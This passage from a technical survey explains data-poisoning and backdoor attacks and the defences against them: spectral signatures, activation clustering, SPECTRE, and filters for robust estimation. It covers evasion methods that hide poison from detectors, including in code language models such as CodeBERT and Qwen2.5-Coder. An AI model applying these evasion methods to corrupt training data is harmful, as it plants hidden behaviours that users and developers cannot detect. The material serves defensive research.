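Some error remains no matter how many points there are. If the attacker can replace clean points instead of only adding to them, they can delete the lowest 1% of the clean values along one direction, which average −2.67, and put the same number of points at 2.68. The mean rises by 0.053, but the variance falls slightly, from 1 to 0.997, because the deleted points contributed about as much variance as the new ones do. The filter would detect nothing unusual. The factor √(log(1/ε)) in its error comes from this kind of replacement in the tails.

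An attacker can cause more error when the defender makes weaker assumptions about the clean data. If the defender knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is proportional to √ε instead of roughly ε. For example, suppose 99% of the values of a feature are 0 and 1% are 10. They may all be genuine, with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, or the attacker may have added the 10s to data whose true mean is 0. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

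### Corruption hidden in one direction

The filter finds suspicious directions by their variance. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart studied data whose variance looks ordinary in every direction. The data follow a standard normal distribution in every direction except one, v, where they follow another distribution, A. Telling such data from fully normal data is called non-Gaussian component analysis. Anyone who knows v can do this easily by projecting the data onto v and looking at the result.

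PCA does not help find v if A has mean 0 and variance 1. The defender can try higher moments, which are averages of third powers, fourth powers and so on. But A may match the normal distribution in its first m moments, for any chosen m. The defender then has to look at moments of order m + 1, and with d features there are about d^(m+1) of them. For 10,000 features and m = 3, that is about 10¹⁶ moments.

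Random projections are also very unlikely to reveal the difference. If u is a random unit vector and t = u·v, the projection of a data point x is

u·x = t(v·x) + √(1 − t²)·g,

where g is an independent standard normal number. With 10,000 features, t is typically about 0.01, so the hidden coordinate supplies only one ten-thousandth of the projection's variance. If A matches the first three moments, the remaining difference from a normal distribution is of order t⁴, or 10⁻⁸. A defender could hope for a direction closer to v, but the chance of |t| exceeding even 0.1 is less than 1 in 10²². An attacker cannot steer a random projection, but a defender cannot expect it to find a hidden direction either.

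Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that this difficulty affects all statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages. These algorithms include PCA, methods based on moments and many other standard techniques. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) restates the result for the case where A matches m moments. Such an algorithm must make either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or at least one query with an accuracy of d^(−m/16). Estimating an average to accuracy a takes about 1/a² points, so a query that accurate requires a vast dataset when m is large.

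These results do not rule out an efficient algorithm of some other kind, but researchers have since extended the lower bounds to more families of algorithms. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) covers a powerful family of methods based on convex optimisation, and *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) covers tests that use low-degree polynomials of the data. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) covers tests that compare a polynomial with a threshold.

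A hidden direction does little damage when estimating a mean, because the attacker can hide a shift of only roughly ε√(log(1/ε)), which is already the filter's guaranteed error. The lower bound therefore shows that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do much better than the filter against an attacker who both adds and deletes points. If the attacker can only add points, there is an efficient algorithm with an error proportional to ε.

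Hidden directions can do more harm when the defender needs the covariance, not just the mean. Suppose the clean data have a variance of only 0.01 along v, and the attacker places 1% of the dataset at 9.95 and −9.95 along v, in equal numbers. The total variance along v is then 1, as in every other direction, and the mean has not moved, so the filter for the mean correctly flags nothing. But the clean data vary little along v, so a model can easily learn a backdoor there, and PCA can no longer detect that low variance.

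The average fourth power along v would expose the attack, because it is about 98 instead of the 3 expected from a normal distribution, but the defender has to find v first. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that a statistical query algorithm needs close to d² points to estimate a contaminated covariance even to within a factor of two, unless it runs for exponential time. This holds even if the attacker can only add points. With 10,000 features, d² is 100 million. If computing time did not matter, a number of points proportional to d would be enough.

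## Does projection find poisoned examples in neural network representations?

A filter that looks for excess variance can find poisoned points only if they add enough variance to stand out from the variation in the clean data. Poisoned photographs usually don't, because a coloured pixel or a small sticker changes an image much less than one photograph of a deer differs from another. Defenders therefore train a network on the suspect data first, and then look for excess variance in its representations.

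### Why training makes poisoned examples stand out

Suppose an attacker adds a coloured pixel to photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". Everything else in those images indicates a truck, so the pixel is the only feature that predicts the label. A network can fit these examples only if the pixel outweighs all the truck features. Adding the pixel therefore changes the input very little but produces a large change in the representation by the later layers.

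For example, suppose that 250 of the 5,250 images labelled "deer" are poisoned, that the clean images have a variance of at most 100 in any direction, and that the trigger shifts an image by 3. The trigger then adds only about 0.4 to the variance in its direction, by the formula used earlier for two groups of points. If the network magnifies the shift to 60 and leaves the clean variance at 100, the trigger adds 163, and its direction becomes the one with the most variance.

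Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compared grouping raw images with grouping a network's representations of them on MNIST. They put a trigger on some images of each digit and labelled them as the next digit, so that 10% of each class was poisoned. They then split each class into two groups and measured how well the split separated poisoned from clean images, using the F1 score, which is high only if most of the flagged examples are poisoned and most of the poisoned examples are flagged. The F1 score was 15.8% for the raw images and 99.96% for the representations. When a third of each class was poisoned, the score for the raw images rose to 86%, which was still lower than for the representations.

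### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied the variance argument to representations. They call the extra variance that poisoned examples cause a spectral signature. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Take every training example with a given label and compute its representation in one of the later layers.
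3. Subtract the average representation of that class.
4. Put the results into the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, which is the same as the first principal component.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks the class might contain.
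7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and σ² the largest variance within either group in any direction. If

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a cutoff that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall below.

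The proof first shows that v lies within about 35 degrees of the line between the two averages. This holds because, under the condition, the gap between the averages adds much more variance than σ². The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can be far from their average, to limit how much the two groups overlap along v.

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% is, so it is weakest for attacks that use few examples.

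Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, using a coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In the 16 attacks in their main results, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images. One round of removal eliminated every poisoned image in nine of the attacks and left 57 of 250 in the worst case. After retraining, the network gave triggered images the attacker's label at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The method found nothing when they applied it to raw images.

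The method also discards a lot of clean data. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from every class, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set. If the defender allows for 500, it removes at least 14%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images nevertheless stayed between 92% and 93%. Removing clean images may reduce accuracy more when the dataset is small or a class is rare.

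A varied class could hide the signature, because its clean examples would add variance of their own. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" and poisoned it with automobiles. The method still removed every poisoned image in all eight attacks.

### Activation clustering

Spectral signatures rank the examples in each class but do not show whether a class contains any poison. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues used on MNIST, adds a test for this. They reasoned that a network can give a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and that its activations should differ too.

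The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer for all examples with one label and reduces them to ten dimensions. It then splits them into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. It reduces the dimensions first because distances in very high dimensions barely distinguish near points from far ones. Chen and colleagues found that independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent, worked better than PCA. Using six or fourteen dimensions instead of ten made little difference.

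K-means always produces two groups, even in a clean class. To check whether one is poisoned, the defender can train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If its predictions mostly match the labels, the group is probably clean. If it assigns most of the examples to another class, they are probably poisoned, and the attacker probably took them from that class.

A quicker test compares the groups' sizes, since clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, but it can be misleading. In the experiments, a clean class of handwritten 4s split 30/70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71. The slower test identified both correctly.

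Chen and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of US traffic signs and on film reviews. They poisoned 15% or 33% of the speed-limit signs with stop signs that had a sticky note attached, and 10% of the negative reviews with positive ones that ended in a made-up signature. The method separated the poisoned examples perfectly in both datasets, and almost perfectly when the poison came from several classes at once.

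These contamination fractions are high, and for the traffic signs they had to be, because the backdoor did not work at 10% or less. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that need only a few examples.

Chen and colleagues also repaired a model without discarding the poisoned images. They restored the images' original labels and continued training. On MNIST this took 14 passes through the relabelled data, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

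### When the leading direction is the wrong one

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that both methods often failed against smaller or more varied attacks. They labelled pictures of trucks as "deer" in CIFAR-10 and used a single altered pixel as the trigger. In some attacks they divided the poisoned images into two or three groups, altered a different pixel in each, and altered all of those pixels together at test time. The table shows how often the trigger worked after each defence.

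| Poisoned images | Different pixels | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 | 1 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 1 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| 500 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| 125 | 3 | 62% | 35% | 55% | 0% |

Spectral signatures worked only against the largest single-pixel attack. Tran and colleagues had good results with 250 poisoned images, so success seems to depend on the classes and triggers as well as the number of images. Against 125 images poisoned with one pixel, the defence removed clean images and the backdoor became stronger. The version of activation clustering in this comparison removed a fixed number of examples at random from the suspect group, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

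The failures occur because clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose they have variance 100 along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2, and that 5% of the class is poisoned and sits at 10 on axis 2. The total variance is then 95 along axis 1 and 5.7 along axis 2, so the leading direction is axis 1, where the poisoned examples look ordinary.

SPECTRE fixes this by whitening, which means rescaling the data so that the clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening divides the variance along axis 1 by 100 and leaves axis 2 unchanged. The total variances become 0.95 and 5.7, so the leading direction is now axis 2, which shows the poison.

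The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data. The ordinary estimate would give variances of 95 and 5.7, and dividing by those makes both equal to 1, so neither direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering does not reduce the poisoned share of the data, whether the data is left unwhitened or whitened with the ordinary estimate. SPECTRE therefore uses the robust covariance estimate that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested in 2017.

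For the 4,096-dimensional representations in these experiments, that estimate would need billions of images, but each class has only about 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first projects the representations onto their top k principal components, where k is at most about 100.

No single k worked for every attack. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, the defence needed k to be 55 or less, because the clean data had too many extreme values in the later components. In another, with only 31 poisoned images, it needed k to be at least 85, because the signature lay outside the earlier components. SPECTRE tries each k, removes the most suspicious examples, and uses the rest to whiten the whole class again. It then keeps the k that gives the highest average suspicion score, since poison should stand out strongly when the remaining examples are clean. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in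 the worst case. With k fixed at 20, the average was 77% and the worst case was 0%.

The final step is the scoring. After whitening, the defender could score each example h by its squared length, which counts all directions equally, or by its squared projection onto the leading direction alone. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score,

hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(λ₁ − 1)).

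Here S is the covariance matrix of the whitened data, λ₁ is its largest eigenvalue and α is a number the defender chooses. With α = 0 the score is proportional to the squared length, and as α grows it approaches the squared projection onto the leading direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the leading direction e⁴, or about 55, times as much weight as a direction with variance 1. Against 500 poisoned images with one pixel, scoring by the leading direction alone left 118 in the data and scoring with α = 4 left none. Against 62 poisoned images with three pixels, scoring by length left 22 and scoring with α = 4 left 5.

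In an experiment with a three-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed 123 of 125 poisoned images with whitening based on a robust estimate, 37 with ordinary whitening, and none without whitening.

SPECTRE also removes fewer clean examples, because it identifies the class under attack and removes examples only from that class. It identified the right class in every experiment where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time without a defence. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images, so about 125 clean ones are lost instead of 3,500. However, like spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned.

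### Attacks that avoid separation

All three detectors assume that training separates poisoned representations from clean ones. In 2018, Chen and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to prevent this, because the poisoned examples would have to resemble the target class inside a network whose design and training the attacker does not control.

Attackers can get around this by using poisoned examples that already resemble their label. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images have plausible labels and no visible trigger, and the attacker shows the trigger only at test time. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the defence found almost half of the poisoned images. The defender also had the advantage of knowing which class to search.

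In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues tested the assumption that poisoned and clean examples have separate representations. The separation arises because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so they designed poisoned datasets in which that link was weaker. The clean and poisoned representations then overlapped. The backdoors still worked, but detectors that rely on separation largely failed, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE. A backdoor can therefore work without the separation it commonly produces, so a defender who finds no signature cannot conclude that the data are clean.

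Robust whitening can only magnify a difference that exists, so it does not solve this problem. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on a backdoor in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. Results varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE could not separate poisoned examples from clean ones, even when it searched only the target class.

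The owner of a code-writing model can legitimately hide a harmless backdoor in it as a watermark, to prove later that someone has copied the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, spread the trigger for such a backdoor over separate characters in the text and report that spectral signatures rarely detected it.

### How many directions do code models need?

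Programs with the same purpose can look very different, so a backdoor in a code model may leave its signature in several directions. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore adapted spectral signatures to score each example on the top ten singular vectors instead of only the first, and later researchers adopted ten as the default.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested that choice in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). They trained two older code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, to summarise Python functions. The backdoor made the models give the same false summary for any function that contained a trigger. They used three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of code that does nothing, randomly varied code that also does nothing, and changes adapted to each function. The adaptive triggers come from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023). Without a defence, every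 attack on CodeBERT succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

They then tried the defence with 1 to 50 singular vectors, removing 10% or 15% of the data. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after retraining, averaged over both models and all three triggers.

| Poisoned share of the data | 1 to 3 singular vectors | 10 to 50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
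| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At 1% poisoning, using more directions made a very large difference. A small amount of poison adds little variance, so its signature probably lies outside the first few components, as it did in the weaker attacks on CIFAR-10. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer directions are better at 5% and 10%, but those differences are well within their margins of error.

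Catching every poisoned example is also easier at 1%, because the defence removes at least ten times as many examples as there are poisoned ones. It therefore removes at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one, although the quality of the summaries hardly changed.

Le and colleagues also looked for the best settings for each attack. In five of the nine combinations of trigger and poison rate, these gave a lower attack success rate than the usual settings, by 50 percentage points on average. Against randomly varied triggers, they cut the success rate from 100% to 4% at a 5% poison rate, but left it at 99% at a 10% poison rate. Le and colleagues found these settings by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

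A high detection rate may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and the defence removes 1,500 examples, including 900 of the poisoned ones. It has caught 90% of the poison, but 100 (1.2%) of the remaining 8,500 examples are poisoned. In these experiments, 1% was enough for a perfect attack. Le and colleagues found that the share of poison caught correlated only weakly with whether the defence had worked (rank correlation 0.31), while the share of the remaining data that was clean correlated much more strongly (0.76).

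They got a more extreme result in a test on a newer language model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, where they poisoned 1% of the data. With the fixed trigger, the defence left less than 0.1% of the remaining data poisoned, so it had removed more than 90% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded every time. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

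Le and colleagues report that using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 halved the attack's success rate on this model for the other two triggers, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. This is weak evidence that the extra vectors help. For the randomly varied trigger, the remaining data were 99.9568% clean with both settings, so the extra vectors do not seem to have removed more poison. The rates of 25% and 12.5% could also come from a test with as few as eight prompts.

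### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attacks on code models do not use a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied one in which the attacker replaces secure code in the training data with insecure code that does the same job, and leaves the written description of the task unchanged. The poisoned examples share no added pattern that training could amplify.

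Improta poisoned 5% to 20% of about 1,200 training examples for CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, on CodeT5+ with 20% poison, where the method found only a quarter of the poisoned examples and half of the examples it flagged were clean. With 5% poison, it flagged about 120 examples, including about 17 of the 60 poisoned ones, so removing everything it flagged would have discarded more than 100 clean examples.

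The method flagged about a tenth of the data each time, so random guessing would have found about a tenth of the poisoned examples. With CodeT5+ representations, the method found two to three times as many. With CodeBERT representations, it matched random guessing when 5% of the data was poisoned and did worse at every higher rate, finding only 2% of the poisoned examples when they made up a fifth of the data.

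Improta tested activation clustering with two ways of reducing the dimensions and two ways of forming the groups, and no combination worked consistently well. The highest F1 score was 0.40, and the method was very unstable. On clean data, one version flagged 1% of the examples and another flagged 61%.

Semgrep, an ordinary security scanner that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better than either method, with an F1 score of 0.40 at 5% poison and 0.70 at 20%. It doesn't need the poisoned examples to resemble each other, because it looks for the vulnerabilities themselves. But it flagged 91 of 1,200 clean examples, and it can find only the kinds of vulnerability its rules describe.

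### Tabular data

Tables of records, such as loan applications, contain both numbers and categories like occupation. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) developed a backdoor whose trigger can alter both. They chose the trigger to move records towards the attacker's class while keeping their values close to common ones. They tested it on five datasets covering census incomes, bank marketing, forest types, credit card fraud and particle physics. With 2% of the records poisoned, the trigger worked more than 88% of the time on every dataset and model.

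Spectral signatures failed to detect or remove the poison in more than 75% of cases at that rate, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave the defender the true number of poisoned records and used the attack settings they considered easiest to detect. The defence did best on bank marketing, the smallest dataset. In most cases, scores in the other classes looked the same as those in the target class, so the defence removed as many records from clean classes as from the target class. This reduced the model's accuracy.

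Methods that look for outliers in the original records did no better. The census data contained 520 poisoned records. Isolation Forest, which looks for points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, flagged 520 records, all of them clean. DBSCAN, which looks for points in sparsely populated regions, found 94 of the poisoned records but also flagged 14,204 clean ones, more than half of the clean data.

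### Using suspicious examples without deleting them

A defender can also use an imperfect detector for clues about what poisoned examples look like. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) does this in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only the model updates to a server. Each participant uses spectral signatures and activation clustering to find suspicious examples, then trains a small generator to imitate them. The server combines the generators and uses their output to train the finished model to give no definite answer to such inputs, while keeping its answers to clean ones.

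In tests on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, with up to 40% of participants malicious, the method reduced the success of backdoors to as little as 3.9% and kept accuracy on clean images above 91%. Wrongly flagging a clean example may do less harm here, because the participant keeps it in the training data. But the method assumes that malicious participants, who may poison their own data, still run the detection and train their generators as instructed.

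## What happens when poisoned points lie inside the retained subspace?

The detectors described so far detect large residuals, excess variance or, in a neural network, representations that separate from the rest. An attacker can avoid all three by placing poisoned points along directions in which clean data already vary. Points in the retained subspace have no residual, so projection leaves them unchanged.

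In an earlier example, 25 poisoned points at 1 on axis 1, each labelled −4, cancelled the effect of a hundred clean points and brought the weight on that axis to 0. PCA correctly keeps axis 1 even with the poisoned points in the data. But each clean point lies about 0.1 off the axis and each poisoned point lies exactly on it, so a filter that removes the 5% of points with the longest residuals removes six clean points and no poisoned ones, and the weight falls to −0.05. Knowing the clean subspace exactly would not help, so trimmed principal component regression also checks the label errors.

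### Genuine features with false labels

Label flipping is the clearest case, because every feature vector is genuine. The harm depends on which labels the attacker flips. Suppose the data have two independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, so PCA has no basis for discarding either. The correct label is +1 when the first feature is positive and −1 when it is negative. Least squares fitted to the correct labels gives the weights (0.80, 0), and the sign of the prediction is always right.

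If the attacker flips 5% of the labels at random, the weights shrink to (0.72, 0) and every prediction keeps its sign. The attacker does more damage by flipping positive examples whose second feature is very low and negative examples whose second feature is very high. If the flipped examples are the most extreme 5%, the weights become (0.72, 0.21), the boundary turns by 16 degrees, and the model misclassifies 8.9% of clean inputs.

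Real label-flip attacks can be weaker than this example suggests. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried one on the Enron spam collection. They added copies of test emails with flipped labels, amounting to 3% of the clean data, and chose copies that a clean model would fit badly and the poisoned model would fit well. The error rose by only 2 percentage points, even though the defender only removed emails far from their class centre. Attacks that also chose the features raised the error by 15 to 20 points against a wider range of filters.

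### Five filters and three attacks

For those stronger attacks, Koh and colleagues tested five filters, one at a time:

- The SVD filter assumes that clean data lie near a low-dimensional subspace. It keeps the smallest number of singular directions that leaves out at most 5% of the sum of all squared feature values, and scores each point by the length of its residual.
- The slab filter, described earlier, measures each point's distance from its class centre along the line between the two centres.
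- The distance filter measures each point's full distance from its class centre.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and scores each point by how badly the model fits it.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest point.

The defender fitted each filter to the poisoned data, removed 5% of each class and trained a linear support vector machine on the rest. The attacker added poisoned points equal to 3% of the training data, about 124 emails for Enron and 750 film reviews for IMDB. Without poison, the test error was 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB. The table shows the lowest error among the five filters.

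| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Under the min-max attack, a defender who used only the SVD filter had an error of at least 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB. The influence attack would have been just as effective if the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters had been left out of the comparison. The slab filter was more useful, reducing the error by a few percentage points.

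### Why coordinated points pass the SVD filter

The attacks put many poisoned points in almost the same place. Suppose these points make up 3% of the data, have the same average squared length as clean points, and all lie in one direction in which clean points have no component. That direction then holds 3% of the sum of squares. The filter discards the weakest directions, up to a total of 5% of the sum of squares, so it discards this one only if all the weaker directions together hold less than 2%. With thousands of word counts as features, the weaker directions probably hold more than that. The filter then keeps the attacker's direction, and the poisoned points have almost no residual.

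If each of the 124 emails had its own direction instead, each direction would hold only about 0.02% of the total. The filter would probably discard many of these directions, leaving the corresponding emails with long residuals. The SVD filter is therefore better at catching unrelated errors than a coordinated attack. The Enron experiment does not distinguish between two possible explanations: the poisoned points may have been in the clean subspace from the start, or they may have pulled the retained subspace towards themselves.

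Clustering also defeats two of the other filters. Six points close together pass the nearest-neighbour filter however far they are from everything else. The loss filter has trouble because a model that fits one of the clustered points fits them all, so fitting them reduces the total training loss much more than fitting a single isolated point would.

The attacker doesn't lose any power by clustering. Koh and colleagues prove that for support vector machines and logistic regression, any weights the attacker can produce with many different points are also achievable with just two locations, one for each label. For a support vector machine, the argument is short:

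1. A point labelled +1 pulls the weights in the direction of its features x, as long as its score is below 1. Points with higher scores have no pull.
2. The total pull of m such points is the sum of their features, which equals m times their average.
3. The average also has a score below 1, so m copies of it exert the same pull.
4. The average passes the filter if the filter's allowed region is convex. The regions allowed by the SVD, slab, distance and loss filters all are.

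The proof assumes that the allowed region stays fixed when the attacker moves the points. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

Clustering the poisoned points does not get them past the distance and slab filters, because 3% poison can barely move a class centre. To evade these filters, the attacker works out their limits and searches for the most harmful points inside them. The KKT attack first chooses a bad set of weights, then looks for two locations where the poisoned gradients cancel the clean ones at those weights. Hoang's attack uses the same balance.

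The min-max attack also requires the poisoned points to fit those bad weights well, so that they have small errors once the attack has worked. An older version without this requirement caused only 10% error on Enron because the loss filter caught its poisoned points.

These attackers knew the training data, the test data and the defender's settings. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter, which then greatly reduced the damage. A stronger penalty on the weights could not replace filtering. Against the distance filter, the error generally rose with the penalty, probably because a heavily penalised model is less able to fit clean and poisoned points at the same time.

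### When there is little room to attack

The same attacks hardly affected a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the reason. They projected each dataset onto the weights of a classifier trained on clean data, which gives every point a position on a single line, and measured three things along it:

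- the gap between the averages of the two classes;
- the standard deviation within the classes;
- the width of the region in which the attacker may place points.

They then ran the best available attacks with 3% poison and no filter. The table gives their results for support vector machines. The last column is converted from their ratio of gap to width.

| Dataset | Rise in error, percentage points | Gap ÷ standard deviation | Width ÷ gap |
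|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 4 |
| MNIST, digits 6 and 9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 4 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 3.2 | 9.65 | 3 |
| MNIST, digits 4 and 9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 7 |
| Dogfish (images of dogs and fish) | 7.9 | 5.14 | 20 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 100 |

Accuracy on clean data did not reliably predict these differences. The Adult classifier had an error of 21.5% on clean data, but the attacks added little to it. When Suya and colleagues removed the Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still added 33 percentage points.

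They also prove a limit on the damage. It applies to an undefended linear classifier with plenty of data, and for the hinge loss it follows in four steps:

1. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the test error is no higher than the average loss on clean data.
2. Losses are never negative, so the poisoned model's loss on clean data is no higher than its total loss, which adds ε times its average loss on the poisoned points. Here ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones.
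3. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so this total is no higher than the clean model's would be on the same data.
4. No poisoned point can cost the clean model more than 1 plus the width of the allowed region, measured in the model's scores.

The error after poisoning is therefore at most

clean loss + ε(1 + width).

With a clean loss of 0.02, 3% poison and a width of 6, the bound is 0.23. With a width of 100 it is 3.05, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is loose even for narrow regions, and a large value does not prove that a dataset is vulnerable.

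Suya and colleagues derived the exact optimal attack for data with a single feature, where the two classes are Gaussian with equal variances and the model's weight can only be +1 or −1. The attacker only needs to place points at the two ends of the allowed interval, giving those at each end the label of the class on the opposite side. If these points reverse the sign of the weight, the error on two classes whose means are four standard deviations apart rises from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise the attacker can only shift the threshold. Both are harder when the classes are far apart, and a narrow interval limits the influence of each poisoned point. With one feature, no projection can remove the attack without also removing the signal.

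On Enron, the distance and slab filters together reduced the width of the allowed region from about 100 times the gap to about 9 times. The attacks still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without filters. The improvement was probably so small because the filters hardly changed the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, so the two classes overlapped as much as before.

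Better features might increase the gap. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers on representations from several neural networks to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10. As the networks improved, the ratios of gap to spread and gap to width both rose, and poisoning did less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error from poisoning. The comparison covers only a handful of networks, all trained on clean data. Suya and colleagues describe their findings across datasets as correlations and have not shown that these ratios cause the differences in damage.

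A defender could still use the ratios as a guide when choosing a projection. PCA ignores labels, so it may keep a direction that gives the attacker plenty of room to place poisoned points and discard one that separates the classes.

### Hiding in the noise of a regression

In regression, where labels are numbers, a poisoned point can also hide among the ordinary errors in the labels. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that maximises

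α × (model's error) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection).

The risk is lowest for a point that lies exactly one standard deviation of the clean errors above or below the clean model's prediction. An attacker with α = 1 ignores detection, while one with α = 0.1 cares mostly about avoiding it.

A simple case shows what such points can do. Suppose the clean data have one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and label noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker supplies 30% of the data, half at 2 with labels σ too high and half at −2 with labels σ too low. Least squares without an intercept then gets the slope wrong by

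(0.3 × 2σ)/(0.7 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.32σ,

which adds about 0.1σ² to the average squared error on clean inputs. That is 10% of the error that the noise already causes. Noisier data therefore allow more damage, but an attacker who stays this close to the clean data needs a lot of points to do much.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replaced up to 45% of the training points in four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. The defences included:

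- TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model and keeps the points with the smallest errors, much as trimmed principal component regression does after projecting;
- Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence than least squares does;
- Sever, which looks for excess variance in the gradients;
- Proda, which fits models to many small random groups of points and refits each to the points with the smallest errors;
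- DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted examples to find harmful points.

Against the stealthiest attack, most of the defences tested gave a higher error than no defence. In one synthetic example, TRIM removed several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. In another, where TRIM was given the number of poisoned points, it began to miss some of them when they made up about 24% of the data. By then the poisoned points had pulled the model so far towards themselves that clean points could have larger errors than poisoned ones. TRIM, Sever and Proda generally did well when there was little poison and worse as it increased.

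Part of the harm may come from the settings. Defences that need a fixed rejection rate were set to reject 40% of the points every time, because the attacks went up to 45%. With little or no poison, this discards a lot of clean data. The stealthiest attack also did the least damage to an undefended model, so there was less for a defence to repair.

The paper also proposes a defence, BayesClean, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects points whose labels lie too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. It can be used without knowing how many points are poisoned. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data were poisoned, and about as well with less. Sever is the only defence in these tests that uses a projection, and it projects gradients rather than features. The experiments therefore don't show how stealthy attacks would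 fare against a defender who reduces the features first.

### Looking at each point's neighbours

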